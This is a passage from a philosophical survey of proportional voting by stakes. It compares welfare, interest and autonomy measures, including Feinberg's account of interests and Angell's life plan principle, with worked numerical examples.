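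The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thought the debate had wrongly treated full comparability and no comparability as the only alternatives. He thought it clear, for example, that the other Romans lost more than Nero gained when Rome burned. His *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (1970) works out what we can conclude when comparisons are only partly possible. Suppose we know only that each person's true numbers lie between half and double those in the table. Even if we halve Ida's and Jonas's numbers and double Karim's, B still beats C by 5 to 4. The votes between A and B and between A and C could go either way. So we can reject C, but we can't choose between A and B.

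List answers that comparing people's welfare can be possible even if the evidence doesn't settle the comparison. He borrows an analogy from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that the evidence about how people speak always fits several incompatible translations. People still manage to translate by relying on conventions. List thinks two conventions are reasonable for welfare. One is to assume that certain observable signs, such as facial expressions or what people say about their pain, indicate the same welfare in everyone. The other is to choose two reference situations and assume that the difference between them is worth the same to everyone.

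Suppose a town can pay for either a dialysis clinic or a wider road. We score welfare from 0, for severe deprivation, to 100, for having everything one could need. Nadia, a patient, thinks life without the clinic would be about as good as a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of 100 and a 70 per cent chance of 0, so we put her at 30. By the same method, we put her at 70 with the clinic. A commuter is at 70 without the wider road and 71 with it. Nadia's stake is 40 points and the commuter's is 1, so hers is 40 times as large. Someone could object that the commuter feels everything more deeply than Nadia does, but the town would be right to ask for evidence of that.

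The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth proposed another possible unit, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. Ng uses it in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* to defend comparisons between people. If we count one such step as equal for everyone, a change that moves Nadia by 40 steps matters as much as one that moves the commuter by 40. This only works if well-being consists of experiences. It also gives larger stakes to people who can make finer distinctions between their own feelings, though it isn't clear that they have more to lose.

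### Scoring everyone from 0 to 1

Giving each person's best option a score of 1 and their worst a score of 0 seems fair, but it removes any difference in stakes when there are only two options. Nadia would score the clinic 1 and the road 0, the commuter would do the opposite, and they would have equal votes because each would have a stake of exactly 1. With more options, people can still have different stakes in a particular pair, but everyone's best and worst options are always 1 apart. Flanigan and colleagues make a similar point about the common practice of scaling each voter's values to add up to 1, which amounts to assuming equal stakes if one measures stakes by that sum.

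In the example with Ida, Jonas and Karim, scaling from 0 to 1 gives sums of 1.5 for A, 1.9 for B and about 1.67 for C. B still wins, but C overtakes A because Ida's loss of 10 now counts for no more than Karim's loss of 2 when he gets B instead of C.

The scaling is more plausible if 0 and 1 stand for the worst and best lives a person could have instead of the worst and best options on the ballot. Losing the clinic would then move Nadia a long way down the scale, and losing the wider road would barely move the commuter. Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, thinks this is the right way to compare people if well-being is satisfied preference, with 1 for someone whose preferences are fully satisfied and 0 for someone at the bottom of their own ranking. But he doesn't think the result is what matters morally. For example, two people might stand to lose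 the same job, and one of them might also dream of ruling an empire. The dreamer's scale has to include the empire, so losing the job counts as a smaller stake for the dreamer, who may need the job just as much.

If nobody can compare people's stakes, equal votes may be the best we can do. Brighouse and Fleurbaey cite an informal argument by Jonathan Riley that simple majority rule comes closest to utilitarianism in that case. Pivato (2014) shows that if people's welfare numbers come from certain plausible random processes, then in a large population the option with the most total welfare will very probably beat every other option in a simple majority vote. We can't rely on this result when people with large stakes are mostly on one side, as Nadia and the other dialysis patients are.

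In *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025) study votes between two options under rules that must treat everyone's reports alike, so officials can't simply give patients more votes. They find that with two voters, a rule that ignores how strongly people feel always does best on average. With three or more, a rule that counts intensity can do better than any rule that ignores it.

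### Health, satisfaction and money

Governments and researchers use several units that could serve as rough measures of welfare. Comparing people with any of these units requires assuming that something is the same for everyone.

| Unit | What one unit is | What it treats as the same for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Quality-adjusted life year | a year of life in full health | the value of a year in full health, compared with being dead |
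| Life-satisfaction year | one point on a 0-to-10 scale for a year | what each point on the scale means |
| Willingness to pay | one dollar a person would give up | what a dollar is worth |

Health economists calculate quality-adjusted life years by asking how people would trade length of life against health. If someone thinks ten years with kidney failure are as good as six in full health, each of those ten years counts as 0.6. This measure works quite well for Nadia's clinic, but it would miss most of what people care about in a decision about a library. It also gives people in poor health a smaller stake in their own survival. Suppose two people will die unless a plan passes, and each would otherwise live ten more years, one in full health and the other with kidney failure. Their stakes are 10 and 6 quality-adjusted life years, so the person with kidney failure would get fewer votes on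 whether they live, which would be hard to justify to them.

Life-satisfaction years cover much more. Someone who drops from 7 to 6 for three years loses three of them, whether the cause is illness, loneliness or a longer commute. But we can't be sure that one person's 7 means the same as another's. As *Happiness Studies and the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Satisfaction* points out, this old theoretical problem became a practical one once policymakers started to use the surveys. Basing voting weights on the answers would make it worse by giving people a reason to exaggerate. Someone already at 10 also can't report any gain, however large.

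Willingness to pay inflates the stakes of the rich, just as selling votes would. Suppose a town is deciding whether to keep a bus route. Ten passengers rely on it, and one rich resident wants the buses off his street.

| | Each passenger | Rich resident |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Most they would pay to get their way | $2,000 | $30,000 |
| Share of income | 10 per cent | 3 per cent |

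In dollars, the resident's stake is 15 times a passenger's, and he outvotes all ten by 30,000 to 20,000. But a passenger would give up a tenth of their income to keep the bus, while he would give up only about a thirtieth of his to get rid of it. If losing the same share of income reduces everyone's welfare by about the same amount, each passenger has more than three times as much at stake as he does, and the group has more than thirty times as much. Measuring in dollars inflates his stake relative to a passenger's by a factor of 50, the ratio of their incomes.

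The town could correct for this by dividing what each person would pay by their income. The passengers would then win by 1 to 0.03. But this correction assumes that a dollar is worth fifty times as much to a passenger as to the rich resident, a kind of comparison Robbins said science couldn't justify. Unadjusted willingness to pay also compares people's welfare, because it treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone, which is much less plausible. It is also limited by what people have or can borrow. A patient who will die without a clinic but can raise only $500 can offer no more than $500 for it.

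### Expensive tastes and adapted preferences

Even if we could measure welfare perfectly, it might be the wrong thing to count. Suppose a town can fund either a string quartet or a brass band. Felix has spent years training his ear and can't stand brass, so his welfare would be 60 with the quartet and 40 with the band. Greta enjoys both, and her welfare would be 58 with the quartet and 60 with the band. Felix's stake is ten times Greta's, so it would take eleven people like her to outvote him. This seems unfair to people who are easy to please. Philosophers call preferences like Felix's expensive tastes, because it takes more to make someone who has them as happy as other people.

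Angell and Huseby discuss a related objection from Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca, who want everyone to have the same total amount of voting power and compare having many interests to having expensive tastes. Angell and Huseby reply that voting power isn't scarce across different issues. If Felix gets a vote on something that doesn't affect Greta, she loses nothing. That seems right, but it doesn't help here, because Felix and Greta are voting on the same thing and his extra weight reduces her influence.

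Someone who favours a welfare measure could accept the result. Felix would be much less happy with the band, and a vote is supposed to reflect what will happen to people, whatever made them the way they are. This is more convincing if he can't help his taste. If he trained his ear knowing that it would make him harder to please, the town could estimate his stake from what an ordinary listener would lose. But officials would then have to investigate how people came to want what they want, which is intrusive and probably hopeless on a large scale. Counting objective goods would avoid this, since both residents would get music either way, but it would ignore how miserable Felix would be.

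People can also want too little. Suppose a country is voting on whether to repeal a law that prevents a married woman from taking a job without her husband's permission. Hana, who has lived under this law all her adult life, has stopped wanting a job and would slightly prefer to keep the law. Her stake might be 2 in favour of keeping it if measured by satisfied preferences, but 30 in favour of repeal if measured by objective goods. If officials weight votes by preferences, the women who have adapted most to the law get the least say over it. If officials instead give Hana a weight of 30 and she votes to keep the law, they make repeal less likely. The theorem doesn't apply in this case, because it requires the size of a person's weight and the direction of their vote to reflect the same interests.

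Brighouse and Fleurbaey call adaptive preferences particularly difficult and don't claim to have a solution. But they think people have an interest in running their own lives and in having others recognise them as able to do so. On this view, overruling Hana would harm her in one way even if it helped her in another, and a theory of justice has to weigh the harm against the benefit. This is a reason to count her vote as she casts it, but it doesn't determine how many votes she should have.

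A more practical suggestion is to ask women who have lived both with and without such a law. If most of them say that their lives improved a great deal after repeal, this is good evidence that Hana has more at stake than she thinks. Learning this before she votes might change her mind. But women who moved abroad or fought for repeal may never have been much like her. If officials decide that being free to take a job is good for Hana whatever she or anyone else reports, they are working from a list of goods instead of measuring her satisfaction or preferences. They then have to decide what belongs on the list and how much each item counts.

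## Interest measures

An interest measure starts from a list of things that matter in most people's lives, such as health, livelihood and housing, and scores how far a decision affects each. The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave an influential account of what an interest is in *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*. In the first volume, *Harm to Others* (1984), he considers when the law may punish people for harming others, and treats harm as a setback to someone's interests. In a passage that Cohen (2018) quotes in *Harm*, Feinberg writes that to have an interest in something is to "have a kind of stake" in it.

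In *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg writes that a person has a stake in something if they stand to gain or lose depending on what happens to it. He admits that this definition is circular, because we need some idea of a person's interests before we can tell what counts as a gain or loss for them. So anyone measuring stakes this way still has to work out which interests people have.

Feinberg describes two kinds of interests. Welfare interests are interests in things people need for almost any goal, such as health and enough money. Ulterior interests are interests in long-term goals, such as raising a family or writing a book. People have a welfare interest in their health even if they don't care about it, but they have an ulterior interest only in goals they want to achieve. Hana lives under a law that restricts married women's work and has stopped wanting a job, so she has no ulterior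 interest in a career. But she has a welfare interest in having enough money, and being free to take a job would protect that interest if her husband fell ill or left. She therefore has a stake in repealing the law, even though she has learned not to want a job.

For Feinberg, an ulterior interest requires a stable want for something the person can reasonably hope for and help bring about. A strong desire isn't enough. Football fans may desperately want their team to win, but he thinks few of them have an interest in the result unless they have bet on it. On this account, Dora, who moved abroad and still wants her old town to keep its library, probably has no such interest. She would have one if she had founded the library and still raised money for it.

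### Setbacks people don't feel

A decision can set back someone's interests without making them feel any worse. Feinberg imagines that someone spreads a libel about him among hundreds of people in a remote part of the country. He never hears about it, but it still damages his interest in having a good reputation. In Cohen's example, a colleague secretly blocks a pay rise that someone wasn't expecting, so that person loses money but feels nothing.

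In another of Feinberg's cases, a man spends thirty years building up an institution, which collapses a month before he dies. His friends hide the news, and he dies contented. Feinberg thinks the collapse still harmed the man badly because what he wanted didn't happen. Feinberg also thinks a collapse a month after the man's death would have harmed his interests just as much. This implies that dead people can have stakes in decisions, though few people would want to give them votes.

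Unfelt setbacks are important for measuring stakes because people can't report them. Suppose a country is deciding whether hospitals may sell patients' records. Most patients would never learn who had bought theirs, so a survey of life satisfaction might find no effect. An interest measure that includes privacy would give every patient a stake. A welfare measure that counts satisfied preferences could also give a stake to patients who want their records to stay private, but not to the others.

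### Number, importance and extent

Angell and Huseby don't give a formula for combining the number of interests a decision affects, the importance of each and the extent of each effect. The simplest is to multiply importance by extent for each interest and add up the results:

stake = sum of (importance × extent)

Suppose a town is deciding whether to reopen a quarry. Leila has asthma and runs a guesthouse next to the quarry. The dust would make her ill and drive away half her guests. Marek is unemployed and would get a job there. Nora's street would be slightly quieter, because lorries would no longer bring gravel past her house from another town.

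| Person | Interest | Importance (0 to 10) | Extent (0 to 1) | Score | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | health | 10 | 0.4 | 4 | keeping it shut |
| Leila | livelihood | 8 | 0.5 | 4 | keeping it shut |
| Marek | livelihood | 8 | 0.75 | 6 | reopening |
| Nora | quiet at home | 4 | 0.25 | 1 | reopening |

Angell and Huseby would give each person the same share of the votes as their share of the total stake. Leila would have 8/15 of the votes, Marek 6/15 and Nora 1/15, so the quarry would stay shut. They also mention ranking people by how much the decision affects them and basing votes on the ranks, but prefer strict proportion. If Leila had three votes for coming first, Marek two and Nora one, the vote would be a tie, and Nora would have a sixth of the votes with only 1/15 of the stake.

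The importance scores can bring preferences back in, because Angell and Huseby describe importance as how intensely a person holds an interest. If Marek cares so much about working that his livelihood scores 10, his stake rises to 7.5 and the quarry reopens by 8.5 to 8. If instead Leila is stoical about her asthma and gives her health only 5, her stake falls to 6 and she loses by 7 to 6. She would have less say over the dust because she complains less. Residents would also have a reason to exaggerate, as they do when officials ask them to report their own welfare.

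The town could avoid this by giving each interest the same importance for everyone and letting people's circumstances affect only the extent. If Nora taught the violin at home, for example, the lorries would affect her livelihood as well as her peace and quiet, and officials could check this without asking how strongly she felt. But they would miss differences between people in similar circumstances. Two people may lose the same job, which may be the centre of one person's life and only a source of income for the other.

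The number of interests also depends on how officials divide up the list. If they replaced health with breathing and sleep, and the dust affected each as badly as it affected Leila's health, her stake would rise from 8 to 12. In *Taming the Beast*, a review of *Harm to Others*, Henberg praises Feinberg for treating interests as a network instead of a list. Losing money sets back most of a person's goals, but may help with a few, such as becoming more persevering. Feinberg would judge the effect on the whole network. This avoids counting the same loss twice, but it requires judging how much worse off someone is overall, which is very close to measuring welfare. A town that wants numbers people can check would do better with a few broad interests that overlap as little as possible.

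A decision can help one of a person's interests and harm another. Suppose quarry workers would fill Leila's guesthouse, improving her livelihood by 4 points, but her health would worsen by 4. If the two effects cancel, she has no stake and gets no vote on a plan that would change both her health and her work. If their sizes are added instead, she gets more than half the votes. Cancelling makes sense if we only care about how well off she ends up, but the effects are equal only on the officials' scores. Leila may think that no amount of business makes up for asthma attacks, and adding the effects leaves that trade-off to her.

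A person can also have an interest in someone else's well-being. Feinberg thinks loving parents have such an interest in their child, whereas someone who merely pities a stranger has none in the stranger. This seems true of parents, but if votes on closing a school were weighted by stakes, a child with two devoted parents would add three people's stakes to the total, while a child without a family would add only one person's. To avoid giving children without families the least protection, officials could leave out interests in other people's well-being.

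### Generic, essential and vital interests

In *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle*, Christiano uses a list of generic interests that includes health, friendship, resources and education. He thinks a person's stake really consists of effects on their well-being, which he considers objective. But people disagree about what is good for them and are often unsure, so he thinks a pluralistic society has to work with fairly generic interests. He also thinks people can use the power they get to explore what their interests are.

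This makes an interest measure a public version of a welfare measure. Residents may disagree about why education is good, whether for knowledge, pleasure or a better job, and still agree that closing the library would seriously affect the education of Emil, who goes there with his school. Officials only have to estimate how much a decision affects things that nearly everyone needs, without having to say what makes a life go well. People then vote for the option they think is better.

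The public version can be wrong about a particular person's welfare. A monk who loses his monastery may lose almost everything that makes his life worth living, but Christiano's list might record only the loss of some resources and friendships. The town could add religion to the list, but not everything that matters to someone, and it would still have to compare different people's welfare. Treating the same loss of health as equally bad for everyone is a convention, much like List's suggestion that we treat certain signs of pain as indicating the same welfare in everyone.

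Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, counts only essential interests, which he divides into self-development and self-determination. Self-development means acquiring the capabilities needed to fulfil one's potential. Self-determination means having opportunities to govern oneself with others, which is close to what autonomy measures count. Warren thinks a person's claim to a say should be proportional to how much a decision affects these interests. Food, shelter, education and security matter a great deal to these interests, but missing a new film because the cinema is full doesn't. In the quarry example, Leila's and Marek's interests would count, but Nora's slightly quieter street probably wouldn't.

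Warren thinks this avoids the conclusion that everyone should have a vote on almost everything. It excludes people whom a decision affects only trivially, but it doesn't help if, as Goodin argues, every option a group could have chosen counts. The families abroad for whom the village could have bought mosquito nets instead of benches have an essential interest in the decision, while the villagers, who only want somewhere to sit, might have none. Warren can reply that a claim to influence doesn't have to be a claim to a vote, since he also relies on protest, legal standing and advocacy groups.

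Counting only essential interests can also create a sharp jump at the threshold. Warren doesn't propose a numerical threshold, but suppose a city ignores stakes below 5. A hundred residents with stakes of 4.9 would get no votes, so one resident with a stake of 5 would outvote them all. The city could remove the jump by subtracting 5 from everyone's stake, but then someone with a stake of 10 would have five times as many votes as someone with a stake of 6.

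Having no threshold can seem wrong too. A million people with stakes of 0.001 would outvote a hundred people with stakes of 9, by 1,000 to 900. That is the right result if we only want the largest total benefit, but it is harder to accept if we weight votes to stop people with little at stake from overruling people with a lot. A low threshold that saves officials from measuring tiny effects is probably easier to defend than a high one.

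A more extreme view is that vital interests outrank all others, so no number of lesser interests can outweigh one of them. Feinberg calls staying alive a supreme welfare interest, because nearly all of a person's other goals depend on it. Angell and Huseby think equal moral worth forbids sacrificing some people's vital interests to benefit others, except in extreme cases. But they don't build this ranking into voting weights, and it would be hard to do so sensibly. If health always outranked livelihood, Leila could keep the quarry shut by herself, even if opening it would give a thousand people jobs and make her asthma only slightly worse. Ranking only serious threats to health above other interests would require another sharp threshold.

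It seems better to protect vital interests with rights. Even if the quarry would kill Leila and her stake were 20, four people like Marek could outvote her 24 to 20. A law against dangerous levels of dust would protect her no matter how many people wanted jobs.

### Who decides what is on the list?

People disagree about which interests count, including whether everyone has an interest in having a good character. Suppose a town is voting on a casino that would make some residents greedier and less honest. Feinberg thinks that becoming a worse person harms someone only if they have an interest in being good, so a contented cheat may be a bad person and still be well off. Other philosophers think that good character is in everyone's interest, so a resident could have a large stake in the vote even if they would enjoy how the casino changed them.

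Angell and Huseby object that officials shouldn't settle disputes about justice before anyone votes. This objection also applies to interest measures, including their own, because officials would have to decide which interests matter. A town could reduce the problem by adopting a list of relevant interests in an equal vote, before anyone knew which decisions it would apply to. A minority with unusual interests might lose that vote, but it would know what the list left out and could campaign to change it. That would be difficult if officials made an overall judgement of each person's welfare.

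### Stakes without a claim to a say

Some interests don't seem to entitle people to a say. Angell and Huseby use a moral filter to exclude offensive ones. Suppose a town is voting on a hostel for refugees, and a neighbour opposes it because he wants refugees to suffer. He also worries about noise. The filter would exclude his interest in their suffering but keep his interest in a quiet home, and he could still use the votes he received for that second interest to hurt the refugees.

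A generic list of interests reduces the need to filter out illegitimate ones, because it doesn't include harming others. But Christiano's list includes resources, so it covers the interest of a factory owner who saves money by poisoning a river. Christiano can exclude this interest because he counts only legitimate ones, but only if we already know that the owner has no right to the savings.

In Nozick's marriage example, the four suitors' interests aren't offensive. Warren thinks the example loses its force if we count only essential interests, because other people's preferences shouldn't override the woman's interest in making such an important choice. Stilz, in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, answers that marrying the person one loves is surely a matter of self-development too. She doesn't think weighting the votes solves the problem, because the woman's suitors, parents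 and friends would still have some say, and a man desperately in love could even outvote a woman only mildly inclined to refuse him.

Stilz extends the argument to organisations. Harvard University rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016, more than its students and faculty combined. If the applicants could vote on admissions, Harvard would probably have to admit them. Weighting votes by stake might well increase their majority, since a place at Harvard matters more to an applicant than one more classmate matters to a student. Stilz thinks Harvard has a right to choose whom to admit without giving applicants a say.

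The suitors and applicants seem to have a stake, because the decisions could change the course of their lives, but they plausibly have no claim to a say. Feinberg makes a similar distinction in his account of harm. A sneeze might set back the interests of someone frail enough to be knocked over by it, but the person who sneezed wouldn't have wronged them. Feinberg thinks the law should treat a setback as harm only if it is also a wrong. Christiano uses the idea of protected interests, which people may pursue without anyone else's permission. He suggests that these include choices of friends and partners, and perhaps basic questions of conscience.

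Recognising these people's stakes matters even if they don't get a vote. Stilz thinks the woman should be sensitive to her suitors' feelings when she refuses them. She also thinks Harvard must not reject applicants because of their race, religion or sex, since all citizens have a claim to a fair opportunity for higher education. She distinguishes a duty to take people's interests into account from a duty to give them power over the decision.

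She thinks a vote can be a bad way to protect people's interests. In one of her examples, factories in Peru pollute the air in Bolivia. If both countries voted together, 30 million Peruvians could outvote 10 million Bolivians, so an international commission might treat the Bolivians more fairly. This is a good objection to equal votes, but if votes were proportional to stakes, the Bolivians could win as long as their average stake was more than three times the Peruvians'.

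The marriage example is a bigger problem for the proportionality principle because other people can have large stakes in someone's marriage. The principle therefore doesn't fully protect personal freedom, and we also need a theory of rights. Stilz concludes that this theory, not the all-affected principle, determines who should have a say. For example, she thinks the Navajo Nation alone should decide whether its elementary schools teach in Navajo or English, even though the decision affects English teachers and textbook sellers.

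Stakes may still help determine how far these rights should extend. If one university controlled all of a country's medical training, its applicants would have far more at stake than Harvard's do, which would be a good reason to limit its freedom to choose whom to admit.

### Wealth and the number of interests

If each investment or property counts as a separate interest, rich people may get more votes. Angell and Huseby reply that people without property often have interests in the same decisions. A factory owner may want a new site, but local residents, who may be far more numerous, have interests in clean air, places to walk and affordable housing.

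How much wealth affects a person's stake also depends on how officials score it. Suppose a city is deciding whether to demolish some flats, including four of a landlord's 20 and a tenant's only home. If each flat counts as a separate interest with an importance of 8, the landlord's stake is 32. But if all his resources count as one interest with an importance of 8, and the flats are all he owns, he loses a fifth of them and his stake is 1.6. The tenant's stake is 10 if housing has an importance of 10 and she has nowhere else to go. As in Christiano's account of bargaining, having less to fall back on raises a person's stake.

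Someone who owns houses in five towns can have a stake in the decisions of all five councils. Goodin and Tanasoca would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. Angell and Huseby object with the example of Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. Both fall in love with people in Australia and start to travel there. On Angell and Huseby's reading of the proposal, Albert should get less say in Australia than Brita, because voting in a more powerful country already gives him more power over the world. This seems unfair, since Australia's decisions affect their lives equally.

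The objection is less convincing when people buy their extra stakes. A person who can get votes in a town by buying a house there has an advantage that most people can't afford. Scoring a loss by what the person has left would reduce this advantage, because someone who loses one of five houses still has four. But the owner's friendships and projects in all five towns would still count in full, and rich people can more easily maintain these in several towns.

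## Autonomy measures

An autonomy measure scores how far a decision changes a person's ability to choose and carry out a plan of life. Suppose a council is voting on whether to move the residents of some old houseboats into modern flats. The residents would be warmer and healthier there, but they have built their lives around the river and don't want to leave. An autonomy measure would record a serious loss for them, even though an interest measure might record mostly gains.

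Autonomy also appears in this literature as the reason people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Someone can accept that reason and still measure stakes by something other than autonomy.

### Autonomy as a reason and as a quantity

Angell and Huseby treat autonomy mainly as the reason for giving people a say, but they measure stakes by effects on people's interests. Here is their example of three people and three proposals again, with an immense effect counted as 10 and a very small one as 1.

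| | Proposal X | Proposal Y | Proposal Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes (10) | no (1) | no (1) |
| B | no (1) | yes (10) | no (1) |
| C | no (1) | no (1) | yes (10) |
| Equal votes | fails, 2 to 1 | fails, 2 to 1 | fails, 2 to 1 |
| Votes weighted by stake | passes, 10 to 2 | passes, 10 to 2 | passes, 10 to 2 |

Angell and Huseby conclude that weighting votes by stakes gives people more power over their own lives. They also think it always increases people's chances of winning the votes that affect them most, which is slightly too strong. If three people's stakes in a proposal are 3, 2 and 2, any two of them can outvote the third, just as they could with equal votes.

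The same proposals would pass if the 10s in the table stood for relief from pain instead of control over one's life. So the table supports giving people votes in proportion to their stakes, but it doesn't support any particular measure of stakes. Angell and Huseby come closer to measuring autonomy when they argue against Brighouse and Fleurbaey. They say a decision affects one person more than another because it does more to determine how far that person can control and choose their own life.

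Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, also uses autonomy mainly as a reason for giving people influence. He calls influence over decisions that affect people "a critical aspect of individual autonomy", but he would give people influence over any organisation that regularly or deeply affects their important interests. Warren uses autonomy as both a reason and a measure. He thinks democracy exists to support self-determination and self-development, and he uses the same two interests to measure people's claims to a say. But he rejects unequal votes, because he thinks citizens see the equal vote as public recognition of their equal worth and would take unequal votes to mean that there were different classes of citizen.

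One can also measure autonomy only because it is good for people. Wall's *Autonomy and Options* treats it as one of several components of well-being, which would make an autonomy measure part of a welfare measure. Many people think instead that autonomy must be respected even when it does nothing for a person's welfare. For example, they think a doctor must accept a patient's refusal of life-saving treatment even if the treatment would clearly be best for the patient.

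The choice of role affects what weighted votes achieve. If the weights measure effects on autonomy, and everyone votes for the option that gives them more autonomy, the theorem about weighted voting implies that the option with the greater total autonomy wins. Angell and Huseby don't want to maximise that total. They would think it wrong to take the vote away from a few people even if this increased the autonomy of many others.

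Some philosophers doubt that autonomy is a good reason for giving people votes. In *A Life Plan Principle of Voting Rights*, Angell (2019) mentions Christiano's objection that people can be sovereign over their private lives, but no single voter can be sovereign over a shared decision when voters disagree. Each person in the table gets their way only because there are so few voters. In a city of 100,000 people, someone with a hundred times the average stake has about a thousandth of the votes. Weighting gives such a person hardly any control, although it may help a large group of people like them.

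Autonomy can also give someone a right to decide alone, as in Nozick's marriage example. In Valentini's *Who Should Decide?*, Marc is choosing which charity to support. Valentini thinks the choice is his because the money is his, although the people the charities help may have far more at stake.

### The life plan principle

Under Angell's life plan principle, a person should have a say in a decision if and only if it will actually affect a central life plan that the person has autonomously chosen, or prevent the person from developing or revising such plans.

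The word "actually" excludes people whom the decision could affect only in some remote possibility. Goodin objects that we can't know whom a decision will actually affect until someone has made it, and by then it is too late to decide who should vote. Angell borrows a reply from the political theorist David Owen, who points out that to count a person as affected, we only need to know that the choice will make a difference to them, not which option will win. If a county must close one of two hospitals, everyone who depends on either has a stake before the vote. Like Arrhenius, Angell also treats the principle as an ideal, so it can be correct even if we sometimes find out too late that the wrong people voted.

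The plan must be one the person already has. Angell relies on Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which argues that losing an option is much worse for people who have committed themselves to it. If a country closes its only veterinary school, a student halfway through the course loses the life they have chosen. A school-leaver who might have applied can choose something else, as long as enough good options remain.

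A plan is central if it organises many of a person's other choices. Denying someone an education interferes with their autonomy, but taking a brand of ice cream off the market normally doesn't. Central plans needn't be long-term. Angell thinks someone who never plans more than six months ahead should still have a say in tenancy law, because a sudden eviction would disrupt whatever they were planning.

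Angell takes three conditions for autonomous choice from Raz: the mental ability to reflect on one's goals and work out how to reach them, an adequate range of options, and freedom to pursue what one chooses without interference. The part of the principle about developing and revising plans covers decisions that don't affect people's existing plans but damage their mental abilities or take away too many of their options.

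Angell designed the life plan principle to exclude tourists and small children. Both are included by the all-affected principle and by its main rival, the all-subjected principle, which gives a vote to everyone who is subject to a state's laws. Angell's example is Donald, an American spending a few weeks in Cancún, who has to obey Mexican law and has an interest in when the bars close. Because a defender of the all-subjected principle might reply that most Mexican laws will apply to Donald only briefly, Angell imagines a referendum on rules that will last about three weeks, all of which Donald will spend in Mexico. The rules bind him for as long as they bind any Mexican, but it still seems wrong to give him a vote. The life plan principle doesn't give him one, because his holiday isn't central to his life. A German who visits Norway's Lofoten islands more often and for longer each year may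 eventually earn a vote there, once much of her life revolves around the islands.

Louise, a four-year-old who likes cars, wants a driving licence and a job so that she can buy a car. The law forbids both, but Angell gives her no vote because she can't yet choose plans autonomously. That reason doesn't exclude her from every decision. Suppose a town is deciding whether to replace lead pipes that could damage Louise's brain. Keeping the pipes might prevent her from ever developing plans of her own, so the principle, as Angell words it, seems to give her a vote. Angell could limit the principle to people who are already autonomous, but a measure of stakes with the same limit would give Louise no stake in a decision that could ruin her life. It seems better to say that she has an enormous stake but can't use a vote. The same is true of people with severe dementia, who have a great deal at stake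 in how a care home treats them even if they no longer make plans.

One objection Angell answers is that the principle leaves nobody to make decisions that don't affect autonomy, such as which side of the road to drive on. Angell thinks there are few such decisions. If Britain switched to driving on the right, owners of vintage cars would have to stop driving them, other services such as schools or hospitals would lose money to pay for the change, and some people would care about what it meant for British identity. This reply is plausible, but it makes the electorate larger. If Britain paid for the switch by cutting foreign aid, people abroad whose plans depended on that aid would have a claim to vote on British traffic rules.

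The other objection is that the principle turns unjust wealth into political power, since a superrich person whose life takes place in a dozen countries gets a vote in each. Angell replies that the all-subjected principle also gives this person a vote in every country they visit, and that democracy and justice are separate ideals that we can weigh against each other. This is a fair defence of the principle as an ideal, but a government that used it to allocate votes would have to decide how to weigh democracy against justice.

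### How much of a plan is at stake

The life plan principle determines who gets a vote, and Angell takes no position on whether people with more at stake should get more votes. But the arguments for it suggest what a measure of degree could count: how central the plan is, how much of it depends on the decision, and how much of the loss a substitute could make up for. The simplest formula multiplies them:

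stake = centrality × share of the plan at risk × share that nothing can replace

Suppose a town is voting on whether to turn its fishing harbour into a marina for yachts.

| Person | Plan | Centrality (0 to 10) | Share at risk | Share nothing can replace | Stake | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olga | fish from her own boat | 9 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | harbour |
| Piotr | expand his yacht-repair business | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | marina |
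| Rosa | swim in the harbour each summer | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | harbour |

The harbour wins by 7.7 to 2. Angell would probably leave Rosa out, because swimming isn't central to her life, but that wouldn't change the result. The result would change if Olga had a berth in the next town. If only a tenth of her plan were then irreplaceable, her stake would fall to 0.9, and the marina would win by 2 to 1.4. That seems right, since she would have much less to lose.

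Officials could partly check centrality without asking people how strongly they feel, by looking at how many of Olga's other choices depend on fishing, such as where she lives, what she trained for and what she has borrowed. This would make it harder to exaggerate. But some people organise their lives around a job they hate, and others have a faith at the centre of their lives that hardly shows up in any records. It can also be hard to tell what counts as a substitute. A berth in the next town may be fine if Olga just wants to fish, but not if she wants to fish where her mother did.

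The formula also leaves out suffering that doesn't disrupt people's plans. If public dentists stopped using anaesthetic, their patients would have a lot at stake, although most would carry on with the same jobs, families and projects. Angell and Huseby's own measure would count the pain, because it covers interests in general.

The formula is also biased towards existing ways of life. The marina might give dozens of school-leavers careers they would love, but they score zero because they don't yet plan to work there. Wall thinks an environment that supports autonomy does have a "conservative dimension", which conflicts with the constant change of a market economy. Counting the options people might take up, as well as their existing plans, would correct some of this bias.

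### Measuring a range of options

Raz thinks autonomy requires an adequate range of options, not the largest possible one. In one of his examples, which Wall discusses, a man who has fallen into a pit can't lead his life on his own terms, even if he fell in by accident and nobody is keeping him there.

If adequacy is what matters, people who haven't yet made plans have a large stake only when a decision would leave them with too few options. City teenagers with 300 college courses to choose from lose almost nothing if one closes. But if a village loses its only bus to the college, the teenagers there may have no choice except to work at the local sawmill. Wall prefers to ask which range of options is best for people rather than which is adequate, so he could give the city teenagers a small stake too.

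Either approach requires some way to compare ranges of options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, start from three assumptions that look harmless:

1. If two sets contain one option each, they offer the same freedom of choice, since neither offers any choice.
2. A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. If we add the same new option to two sets, whichever offered more freedom before still does, and sets that were equal stay equal.

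Together, these assumptions imply that we must measure freedom by counting options. For any four options a, b, c and d, a alone offers as much freedom as c alone, so if we add b to each, {a, b} offers as much as {b, c}. Likewise, b alone offers as much as d alone, so if we add c to each, {b, c} offers as much as {c, d}. Any two pairs therefore offer equal freedom. Since {a, b} offers more freedom than {b}, adding c to both shows that {a, b, c} offers more than {b, c}. Any three options therefore offer more freedom than any two, and similar steps show that larger sets always offer more than smaller ones.

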